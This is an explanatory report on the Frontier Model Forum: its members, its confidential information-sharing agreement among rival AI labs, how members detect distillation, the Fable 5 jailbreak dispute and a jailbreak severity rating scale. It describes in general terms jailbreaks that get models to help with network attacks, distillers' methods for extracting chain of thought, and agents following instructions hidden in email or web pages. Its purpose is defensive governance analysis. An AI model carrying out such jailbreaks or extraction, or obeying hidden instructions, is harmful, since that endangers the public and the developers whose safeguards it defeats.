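# The Frontier Model Forum and neutral brokers for safety review between rival AI labs

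## What the Forum is and what safety review between rivals involves

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum, or FMF) is a non-profit organisation that works on the safety and security of the most advanced AI systems. Its six member companies fund it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They are competing frontier labs, meaning companies that develop AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Each learns things that would help the others, such as which tricks defeat a model's safeguards or which tests give misleading results. The Forum gives them an ongoing way to share some of that knowledge.

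Checking a rival's work involves more than sharing knowledge. When a lab claims that a new model is safe to release, or that a new training method makes models more honest, it usually holds far more of the relevant evidence than outsiders do. Many of the people best equipped to examine that evidence work for its competitors. How they could do so, and whether they would need an intermediary other than a group made up of the labs themselves, are open questions in AI governance.

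### Origin and membership

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 and announced an Executive Director that October. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The dated news list in the Forum's *Publications* shows no company joining or leaving since then, though its newest entry is from February 2026. On 4 June 2026, Chris Meserole, the Forum's Executive Director, named the same six firms to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

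Six is the best-supported count of the Forum's members for December 2026, though it rests on a list from June. In November the Forum released a scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, included statements from executives at five member firms but none from Meta. That is only weak evidence that Meta has left.

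To join, a firm must first show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison may use ordinary benchmarks or tests for high-risk capabilities. A lab can therefore trail the leader by some months and still qualify. The Forum deliberately made the definition broad to admit more of the companies that could contribute.

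The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also sets conditions on a firm's conduct. The firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must have a safety process that can delay or suspend a release. It must support outside research, including third-party evaluations, and commit to at least three years of funding and to taking part in the Forum's activities. When the founders first invited others to join, they also required a willingness to share research and information, according to Campus Technology (2023). The later criteria omit this condition, although all six members have since signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement dating from March 2025.

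Some important developers are not in the Forum. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House safety commitment that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Nvidia and xAI are not Forum members, and neither is any Chinese developer. An arrangement that runs only through the Forum would leave all of them out.

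### Mandates, governance and money

The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It focuses mainly on large-scale dangers to the public, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks, rather than on problems such as biased output or copyright infringement.

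When the Forum started in 2023, its founders also meant to support useful models for problems in health, the environment and cybersecurity, according to Campus Technology. The Forum's mandates no longer include that aim.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Meserole told the House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, and he described only risks and priorities.

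An operating board of member representatives oversees the Executive Director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each firm: Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI. Four of the six hold posts in policy or public affairs. Technical specialists take part below board level, for instance in a working group on biological risks made up of experts from inside and outside the member firms.

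No outsider sits on that board. The founders had planned for some outside influence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, a statement from the launch period, says they intended to set up an Advisory Board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide strategy. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions the Executive Director and the operating board, but no advisory board.

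Member fees fund the organisation. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and between 55 and 61 per cent of spending went to programmes. That is enough to pay a small staff to convene experts and write guidance, but probably not enough to pay for independent testing of six companies' models.

Research grants come from the AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million initiative that began in late 2023. The four founding firms contributed to it, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over.

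### What a lab might submit for review

In a safety review, outsiders examine whether a lab's evidence supports its claim that a model or a safety method is sound. How much they can check depends largely on what the lab shares with them.

The most obvious thing for a lab to share with reviewers is the model. The lab can let them query it as a customer would, or give them a version with some safeguards switched off so they can see what it can do without those safeguards. It could also hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, but anyone who copied them would have the lab's product.

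Labs can share test results more easily, but the results are harder to interpret. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test is a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems that the research group SecureBio built with money from the AI Safety Fund. A low score might mean that the model knows little virology. It might also mean that the safeguards made it refuse, that the testers gave it one attempt where a determined user would make fifty, or that they did not let it use a search engine. A reviewer cannot tell which without knowing the test conditions.

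A lab can also submit a written safety argument, often called a safety case, which connects a claim to evidence through explicit steps. The claim might be "this model does not give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon". One step might be that the model failed a set of laboratory questions, and another that nobody could build the weapon without being able to answer such questions. The reviewer looks for the weakest step. Here the second is more doubtful, because a novice might get round a gap in knowledge by other means, and rerunning the test would not reveal that.

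The last candidate is alignment research, the work on making models do what people intend. A typical submission would be a training method with experiments meant to show that it reduces deception or some other fault. AI systems now produce a growing share of this research. Human authors can explain why they dropped one experiment and kept another, but when an AI system made those choices, the reviewer may have only logs and code to go on. There may also be far more papers than any team can read. A lab could have its own model check the work, but a model that shares its training with the author may miss the same errors. A rival's staff and models are a natural source of a second opinion, although labs train on overlapping data and by similar methods, so their errors may overlap.

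### Telling, testing and judging

People use "cooperation on safety" for several activities that require very different things of the labs. The Frontier Model Forum has complained of a similar confusion in its own field. Its workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define information sharing as the "ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge" among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body. Neither term covers checking whether a lab's safety claims are true.

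If one lab discovers a jailbreak and suspects that it works on other companies' models, it can warn a rival. The message may be short, and the sender need not give anyone access to its own model. The rival can try the jailbreak on its own system within the hour, and it loses little if the warning is wrong. This is information sharing in the Forum's sense, but not a review, because nobody is assessing a claim.

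Testing a rival's model requires more, because the owner has to grant access, perhaps with safeguards relaxed, and the tester has to reveal something about which tests it considers important. The results mostly describe how the model responded to particular prompts, which the owner can rerun. Disputes tend to be about whether the tests were fair or realistic, and the raw transcripts can settle at least part of them.

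Judging a rival's safety research is harder still. If a lab reported that a new training method cut deceptive answers by 90%, a rival's researchers could confirm every number and still think the conclusion was wrong, because the model may have learned to recognise the test or the method might fail on larger models. To make their case, they would need the lab's training data, code and records of failed attempts, which are among the things labs guard most closely. Even with full access, two competent teams could still disagree.

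A cross-lab review is a safety review of one lab's work that a rival carries out or that uses a rival's material. Testing and judging both count, as long as somebody compares the result with what the lab claimed. The rival does not have to see the work. For example, a neutral body could run one lab's unpublished tests on another lab's model.

### Why rivals hesitate

Labs have several reasons to be reluctant to let rivals review their work. A training method loses much of its value as a trade secret once a competitor's engineers have read it, since no contract can make them forget it. Giving a competitor access to a model also risks distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Meserole warned the House subcommittee that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. He had foreign rivals and openly released copies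 in mind, but a thorough test by any competitor also produces the large stock of outputs that distillation needs. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other and agree on, and Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information firms can share under antitrust and export-control rules. Labs may also worry about liability, because a frank review that finds a hazard creates a written record that the lab knew of it, and a court might ask for that record.

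### Three arrangements

Labs could organise cross-lab review in at least three ways. Two labs can review each other directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A group of labs can work through a membership organisation such as the Forum. Or two labs can use a broker, a third party that receives material from both, sets the terms of review and settles disputes. The table shows each arrangement in its simplest form.

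| Arrangement | Who sees the material | Who sets the questions | Who decides disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | The other lab | The two labs, by agreement | Nobody; the labs settle or stay divided |
| Members' club | Participating members and the club's staff | The members together | The members |
| Broker | The broker; each lab sees only what the broker passes on | The broker, after hearing both labs | The broker, or a panel it appoints |

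Direct exchange is the quickest to set up because only two parties have to agree. But it gives each lab's material directly to a competitor, and either side can walk away when the findings become uncomfortable. Members of a club don't have to negotiate a new agreement each time, and the club can give them a common vocabulary. The Forum wrote its jailbreak scheme partly because organisations may rate the same jailbreak differently. However, a club like the Forum would have trouble ruling against a member, because the firms in a dispute sit on its board and fund it.

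A broker allows rival labs to have their work reviewed without showing it to each other. However, it must be competent enough to understand both labs' work, and it becomes an attractive target for thieves because it holds two companies' secrets at once. An ordinary auditor, of the kind the White House commitment seems to envisage, examines one company at a time and need not handle a rival's material. Possible brokers include government testing bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They may later include the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), a self-regulatory body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to model on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

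Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's agreement and the labs' voluntary links with CAISI, rather than build new ones. He argued that trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. This argument is strong for warnings about jailbreaks and attackers, because speed matters and the lab that receives a warning can check it. It is weaker for judging research, because the labs need someone with the standing to say that one of them is wrong, and trust between members does not give anyone that standing.

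## How the Forum's information-sharing agreement works

The information-sharing agreement, which Meserole wanted policymakers to strengthen, sets out how the Forum's members may share safety findings. The Forum announced it on 28 March 2025. Over the previous year, its staff had worked with the firms' experts and lawyers to define what rivals could tell each other and to put legal protections in place. The Forum has not published the text, so outsiders have to infer the terms from its announcements, a May 2026 issue brief and Meserole's testimony.

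Before the agreement, the Forum shared information that members had already published. It alerted researchers at other firms to several jailbreaks that Anthropic had described and to OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement lets members exchange findings that they want to keep confidential.

### Who can share, and what

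Only member firms can take part, and sharing is voluntary. The Forum tries to reach the teams in each firm that are building defences against the risks in question. It has not said whether a submission goes to all six firms or only to those the sender chooses, or whether Forum staff read it.

The information a firm shares must concern risks specific to frontier AI. A lab would report an ordinary flaw in its billing software through older channels, such as the information sharing and analysis centres where companies in the same industry warn each other about cyberattacks. The information must also fall into one of three categories.

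Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that could compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning. A jailbreak is the standard example. Another example is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves.

Threat information is about people who try to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A lab might share the internet addresses a criminal group has used to open accounts under false names, or describe how the group tries to steal employees' passwords. Other labs can then check their own logs for the same signs.

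Capabilities of concern are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or acting autonomously. For example, a lab might find that its unreleased model can break into a company network without human help, and warn the other labs that their next models may soon do the same. A lab can make such a finding even if its safeguards are working perfectly and there is no attacker. This is probably the hardest kind of finding to share, because competitors also learn how good the lab's next product is.

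Some important findings fit none of the categories well. If a lab discovered that a common method of training models to be honest stops working on larger models, its rivals would badly want to know. But the finding would qualify for sharing only if members read "weaknesses" broadly, because it is neither an attack nor a dangerous ability.

### What recipients may do with it

In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine purposes for which a firm may use what it receives.

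| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its systems for spotting threats, and build profiles of attackers and lists of warning signs |
| Safe development of models | Change how it develops models for safety reasons, for instance by generating artificial training examples that address a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats in advance |
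| Model evaluations | Design automated tests and red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and makes independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
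| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at noticing odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in its own systems |

These are limits on use, which restrict what people may do with information they have seen, whereas limits on disclosure restrict who may see it. A firm can respect one and break the other. Suppose a lab receives a collection of jailbreaks from a rival. If its engineers use them to work out how the rival's safeguards are built, and copy the design to make their own product cheaper to run, they have disclosed nothing but have used the material for a forbidden purpose. If one of its researchers posts the jailbreaks online so that every developer can defend against them, the purpose is safety, but the post breaks confidentiality.

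Rivals need limits on both use and disclosure, because ordinary secrecy terms protect a company from third parties, but here the recipient is itself a competitor. The Forum has described the limits on use in some detail but has said little about disclosure except that the exchange is confidential and restricted to members. It is unclear, for instance, whether a recipient may pass a warning to a contractor, a large customer or a government.

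Limits on how firms use shared information are hard to enforce. Many safety improvements also make a model more commercially attractive, since businesses prefer to buy a model that attackers cannot easily turn against them. Artificial training examples written to close a safety gap become part of the product like any other training data. The Forum has not explained how it would detect misuse or what would happen to a firm that broke the rules.

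The list also gives a lab little basis for checking a rival's work. A recipient may look for security gaps in its own systems, but none of the nine uses mentions testing whether the sender's safety claims are true. The entry on safety research comes closest, because it refers to independent evaluations. Using a competitor's confidential material to criticise that competitor would still stretch the entry's wording.

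### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum wants policymakers to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting and incident response, though a single event might lead to all three. Suppose a lab learns that criminals have jailbroken its model and used it to attack a hospital. Incident response is the work its technical, legal and security teams do in real time to close the criminals' accounts, find out what went wrong and repair the safeguard, perhaps with help from outside investigators. Incident reporting is notifying a government body within a set period, which the lab must do if a law covers the event. Information sharing would be sending the jailbreak to other developers so that they can protect their own models.

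Members can also share information when there has been no incident. The Forum regards sharing as the better route for near misses, false alarms and puzzling signals that don't meet the threshold for a formal report. It told a workshop in May 2026 that it runs the voluntary channel and has no part in mandatory reporting.

The Forum worries that a badly designed law could create legal duties for firms that share information voluntarily. For example, a law might require developers to notify a regulator within a few days of learning about a serious safety incident. If a lab told the other members about strange model behaviour before investigating it, and the behaviour turned out to be serious, the regulator could argue that the notification period began on the day of the message. The five firms that received the message might also have to ask whether they now had something to report. The Forum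 argued in its brief that if taking part exposes firms to such duties, they "will rationally limit what they share".

This concern is plausible, and it matters most for early warnings, when nobody yet understands the problem. However, the Forum has not cited a case in which a member withheld information for this reason. Its proposed remedy also suits its members, because it wants tightly defined reporting duties drafted with advice from the companies that would have to report. A narrower definition would keep more information in a channel that only six competitors can read. Legislators could address the same concern by keeping a broad duty to report but specifying that a message to other developers does not by itself start the countdown to the reporting deadline.

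Firms may also hesitate to share information with governments voluntarily. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (June 2026) asked for clarity about when an agency might have to make that information public.

### What members have shared

The Forum's fullest account of the channel's first year is its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged repositories of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities. A repository is more useful than a single warning because the recipient can run the whole collection against its own model and see which attacks succeed.

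The Forum also used the agreement to prepare documents on emerging practices for how models should respond to dual-use prompts, along with datasets for testing their responses. Dual-use prompts are requests that a legitimate user and an attacker might word identically, such as a question about growing a virus or finding a flaw in software. Answering all of them would help attackers, but scientists and security staff would be frustrated if models refused every one. Some documents and datasets of this kind are too sensitive to publish, and the Forum wants to share them with a wider group through its channel.

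It is hard to tell how much the exchange has achieved. In May, the Forum reported that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it named no improvement and gave no figures. Its annual report the previous December also gave no figures on the channel's use. Outsiders cannot tell how many jailbreaks each member has shared.

Keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret makes sense, because attackers could use them before developers had fixed them. This is a weaker reason for withholding totals and similar statistics, which would reveal little to an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, urged members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. The authors work at MATS, a research training programme, and FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.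 They also proposed that an independent clearing house publish how many jailbreaks researchers find in each model, how severe they are and how long developers take to fix them.

### Plans for non-members and governments

In the February update, the Forum said it planned to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also planned to set up further secure channels among industry, governments and others "as needed", and to make its practices compatible with incident-reporting systems as they emerged.

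There is little public sign of progress on the first two plans. In May the Forum said it had piloted sharing among its six members and was still "working to expand" the arrangement to other companies and exploring how to share with governments. Meserole's testimony in June mentioned only members as parties. *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's standing page on the agreement, lists the May brief as its latest update. By September the Forum had added no further news of the agreement to its list of publications and had announced no outside signatory, though a pilot could have begun without an announcement.

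The agreement may be able to expand without the Forum adding members. Meserole called it a "side agreement", which suggests a contract separate from membership. If so, a developer such as xAI could perhaps sign it without joining the Forum or paying its fees. Existing members would still have to decide whether they trusted that developer with their jailbreaks.

Governments deal with the labs one at a time. The labs' voluntary links with CAISI, the US testing body, do not depend on the Forum. An official who hears about a jailbreak from one lab may therefore be unable to tell whether the other labs have heard about it.

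The jailbreak rating scheme that the Forum released in November is also at an early stage. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly, and it is taking public comments until 21 December.

### Sharing signs of distillation

The best-known use of the channel is to detect model copying. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three labs were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's reprint, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026).

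The labs have not said what signs they exchange, but the Forum had published a guide to the methods, *Adversarial Distillation*, six weeks earlier. Many of the methods target a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Companies usually hide the full version from users because it makes valuable training data. A distiller may try to extract it by asking for worked solutions to hard science problems, or submit its own model's reasoning and ask for corrections. It may also ask the model to grade answers and explain the grades in detail.

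Honest customers do all of these things too, so a single conversation proves little, and labs have to look for patterns across many conversations and accounts. A distiller can also spread its requests over several companies, so that each sees only part of the pattern. If one lab recognises a group of accounts by its wording or timing, the others can search for the same traits. Sharing probably helps in this way, but this is an inference from the methods, not something the labs have described.

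Sharing information about distillers who hide their identity to get around a ban seems to fit the agreement. They are seeking unauthorised access, which the agreement counts as a threat, and the permitted uses of shared information include profiling attackers and detecting misuse. But every use must serve safety or security, and the labs also have a great deal of money at stake.

The safety argument is that copies can lose the original model's safeguards, as Meserole warned. In coding, for example, the Forum expects that a copy may be good at finding and exploiting software flaws but have learned little of the original's safety training. If the copy's developer releases it openly, anyone can use it for an attack, and the original lab cannot shut it down. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that Chinese companies are trying to distil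 American models into competing ones, some of which could have military applications. It describes the industry's own defences as necessary but insufficient.

The commercial motive is just as clear. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit each year, according to The Star's reprint, and OpenAI accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its work. The line people draw between acceptable and unacceptable distillation also has little to do with danger. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) observed that people largely accept distillation by researchers as long as they are not building a commercial competitor to the model they copy.

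The Forum's own definitions have a similar problem because they depend mostly on consent. The Forum counts distillation as authorised if it happens within a company or under a permissive licence for an open model. A careless developer could therefore be authorised to copy dangerous abilities from an open model, while a developer that copied a closed model without permission would probably still count as adversarial even if it added excellent safeguards.

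The exchange therefore serves both purposes, and the balance depends on what the distiller is copying. The safety case is strong for skills that would help someone attack a power grid or develop a pathogen, and weak for those that only make a cheaper chatbot for writing emails. But the labs cannot easily separate the two kinds of skill, since both draw on general reasoning. Meserole asked for guidance on what firms may legally share and said it would be especially valuable for distillation, which suggests that members are unsure what the law allows.

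Cooperation is also easy in this case because all three labs face the same outside adversary. Cooperating over a flaw in one member's product is more awkward, because the firm that finds it may be a competitor.

### Following one jailbreak from discovery to patch

Suppose testers at Lab A, a Forum member, find a way of phrasing requests that gets the lab's model to help with attacks on company networks. They suspect that other models have the same weakness, so they try the technique on Lab B's public model, and it works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, however, that trying to elicit harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and the Forum has not said whether members allow each other to do this.

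Lab A next has to decide how serious the jailbreak is. Since November, it has been able to use the Forum's rating scheme, which combines scores for how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easily someone could deploy it, and how easily others could discover it. The Forum has documented the scheme but has not said that a submission to the sharing channel needs a rating.

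An earlier draft, which Anthropic developed with industry partners, uses nearly the same four headings and shows how such a rating can work. The assessor scores each heading and adds the scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the assessment stops at 0. The assessor may raise the final level for special reasons, such as the lack of a quick fix, but may not lower it. None of the headings covers how many companies' models the technique works on, although that is Lab A's main reason to contact its rivals.

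Suppose Lab A decides to share a jailbreak. The Forum has documented that the agreement covers jailbreaks and that sharing is voluntary. Lab A's lawyers would probably check that the message reveals nothing unnecessary about its products, though this is an inference. Lab A might also wait until it has fixed its own model, and no public rule limits how long it may wait.

Lab A then sends the prompts and a description through the Forum's channel. The Forum has confirmed that a secure mechanism exists and that members have used it to exchange jailbreaks. It has not said whether Lab A can send the warning only to Lab B, whether it can do so anonymously, or how quickly the warning arrives.

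How other labs would learn of the jailbreak is less clear if an outside researcher found it through Lab A's bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction come with confidentiality terms, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found it legally ambiguous whether the researcher may tell a second affected company. Lab A could presumably share the finding instead. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model explicitly lets researchers report them to other developers.

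Lab B can then run the prompts against its own models, add them to its regular tests and train its safeguards to catch similar requests. Each action is on the Forum's list of permitted uses, but the order is inferred. A typical patch is a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what goes into and comes out of the main model. Anthropic built one in June 2026 after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. It blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

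No published term requires Lab B to fix the problem, to meet a deadline or to tell Lab A what it did. Lab A can retry the jailbreak to see whether it still works. Developers outside the Forum remain exposed unless Lab A contacts them separately.

The Amazon case is the closest real counterpart to this example, since both companies are Forum members, but it went very differently. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the bypass with senior US officials (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). By the evening of 12 June the government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

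Neither Anthropic's account nor the press reports mention the Forum's channel. Amazon may have used it as well as going to the government. One unnamed source told Politico that officials had asked for Amazon's opinion, which may be why it went to them. Nothing the Forum has published prevents a member from telling a government first.

The companies and officials also disagreed about how serious the finding was. The White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work, and that in its own tests several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended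 Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. Amazon could have sent its report to Anthropic through the Forum's channel, but the Forum has not described a procedure for deciding which company was right.

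## The Forum's workstreams and the limits of its model

The Forum has no known procedure for deciding which of two members is right about a jailbreak, but it writes guidance that could make such disputes rarer. Experts from the member firms and elsewhere contribute to this guidance through workstreams on biology, cyber, nuclear, AI security and frontier safety frameworks. By September 2026 the Forum had listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update among its publications. Most are about how developers should test models, set limits or protect their systems, and none is about a particular member's model or research.

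### What the workstreams produce

The biology workstream's latest brief, from July 2026, is about AI agents and biological tools, which are specialised programs for tasks such as predicting a protein's shape or designing a new one. Using these tools well has taken training. An agent, meaning a model that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks, might run them for someone without that training. A test made up only of virology questions for a chatbot would miss this risk. An earlier brief proposed tiers for reporting the results of biological safety tests. Tiers make sense because the details that would convince a reviewer may also help an attacker.

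The cyber workstream covers the use of AI to attack computer systems. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), all six members have published a frontier AI framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. In its framework, a developer sets thresholds of model ability that trigger further tests or stronger safeguards. It must then decide from evidence whether a model has reached a threshold and, if so, which safeguards are sufficient. Two labs that agree on a threshold can still disagree about whether the evidence shows that a model has reached it.

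Experts review all the cyber workstream's material before publication, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*. The review is meant to avoid helping attackers, so it is quite different from a safety review of a lab's claims.

The nuclear workstream's only listed publication is a January 2026 research update on nuclear security, compared with five briefs on biology. Nuclear risks also come up in guidance on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as a group, including a July 2026 brief on testing models in several languages. Such tests matter because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

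The AI security workstream, which focuses on protecting AI systems from attackers, published a brief in June 2026 on emerging security practices for agents. An agent that reads email and web pages may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in them, so giving it access to a company's files creates a danger a simple chatbot does not pose.

The Forum's work on frontier safety frameworks combines these subjects. In 2025 the Forum published technical reports on assessing capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors, which is roughly the order in which a developer would need them. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse, and against AI systems that conduct AI research autonomously or improve themselves. It also documents the known limitations of those safeguards.

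The frameworks leave open what a model should be compared with. Suppose a lab promises extra safeguards if its model gives a novice much more help with a weapon than the novice could get elsewhere. "Elsewhere" might mean textbooks and a search engine, or it might include every model already on sale. If it includes those models, five successive releases could each add a little to the one before without any crossing the threshold, even though the fifth was far more helpful than a textbook. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question that may benefit from common practices across the industry. Until labs agree on a baseline, two of them could reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models.

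### How the jailbreak rating works

The same problem affects the jailbreak rating framework that the Forum released in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

The Forum's framework has four dimensions, nearly the same ones as Anthropic's earlier draft. That draft shows how assessors could score them, though the Forum's scoring may differ. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among Anthropic's partners on the draft, so four of the Forum's six members had worked on a scoring scale of this kind before November. The Forum's version may well have developed from that work.

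| Dimension in Anthropic's draft | What the assessor judges | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | No gain over existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | A technique that works across many kinds of attack |
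| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Much skilled effort by the user | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns hacking expertise, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak scores highly on capability gain if its output would help even an expert hacker. That score falls if the model produces many false leads, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones. A jailbreak that produces excellent attack code but requires hours of delicate prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

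The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: none, low, medium, high or critical. The assessor may raise that level if the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes much more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks. The assessor may also raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

Anthropic illustrates the draft with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw, which no other tool could have found. The capability gain would be large. The technique would score 0 for breadth if it found only this flaw, and 0 for discoverability if a trusted researcher kept it secret. The total would then depend on capability gain and ease of weaponisation. The assessor could still raise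 the final level, because a critical flaw in such widely used software is a listed reason to do so.

Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0. The assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak "none", however easy it is to find or use. CVSS instead rates the flaw itself, so Log4Shell keeps its maximum score of 10 regardless of its age.

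A jailbreak rating therefore depends on what other models can do and is valid only for a particular date. This is sensible, since there is little point in blocking help that attackers can get anywhere. But a lab can also excuse a jailbreak by pointing to a competitor's model that gives the same help. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic based its defence largely on capability gain, arguing that weaker models could find the same flaws. If the assessor accepted that comparison, the rating on the draft scale would fall to zero or close to it. The scale would have helped Amazon and Anthropic identify what they disagreed about, but they would still have needed someone to decide whether the comparison was fair.

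Outside researchers face a similar difficulty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that labs listen to findings from FAR.AI but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. A common scale could make it easier to argue about severity, but it would not oblige a lab to act.

### Outside assessors and the AI Safety Fund

The Forum published its technical report on third-party assessments in August 2025, part of its series on putting frontier AI frameworks into practice. The report is guidance for developers who bring in outsiders to check their work. The Forum has published no assessments of its own, so a lab that wants one has to find an assessor elsewhere and agree with them on access, cost and what they may publish.

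Members' practice is uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviewed the updated frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all of which except xAI's belong to Forum members. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. It credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits. The index rates companies, not the Forum, and it cannot show whether the frameworks would have been worse without the Forum's guidance. It does show that independent audits were still not standard among members after a year of that guidance.

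The AI Safety Fund can support outside assessment indirectly by paying for tests and research that do not belong to one lab. It began its first round of grants in April 2024 and announced further recipients in December 2025. According to Meserole, the Forum had allocated more than $10 million by June 2026. If all of that came from the $12 million initiative, less than $2 million of the original sum was unallocated.

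The fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, a shared test that lets reviewers compare labs on the same questions. Such a test could help with cross-lab review because neither lab can object that its competitor wrote it. But a researcher with a grant still needs the lab's permission to examine an unreleased model or the records behind the lab's claims.

### Where alignment research fits

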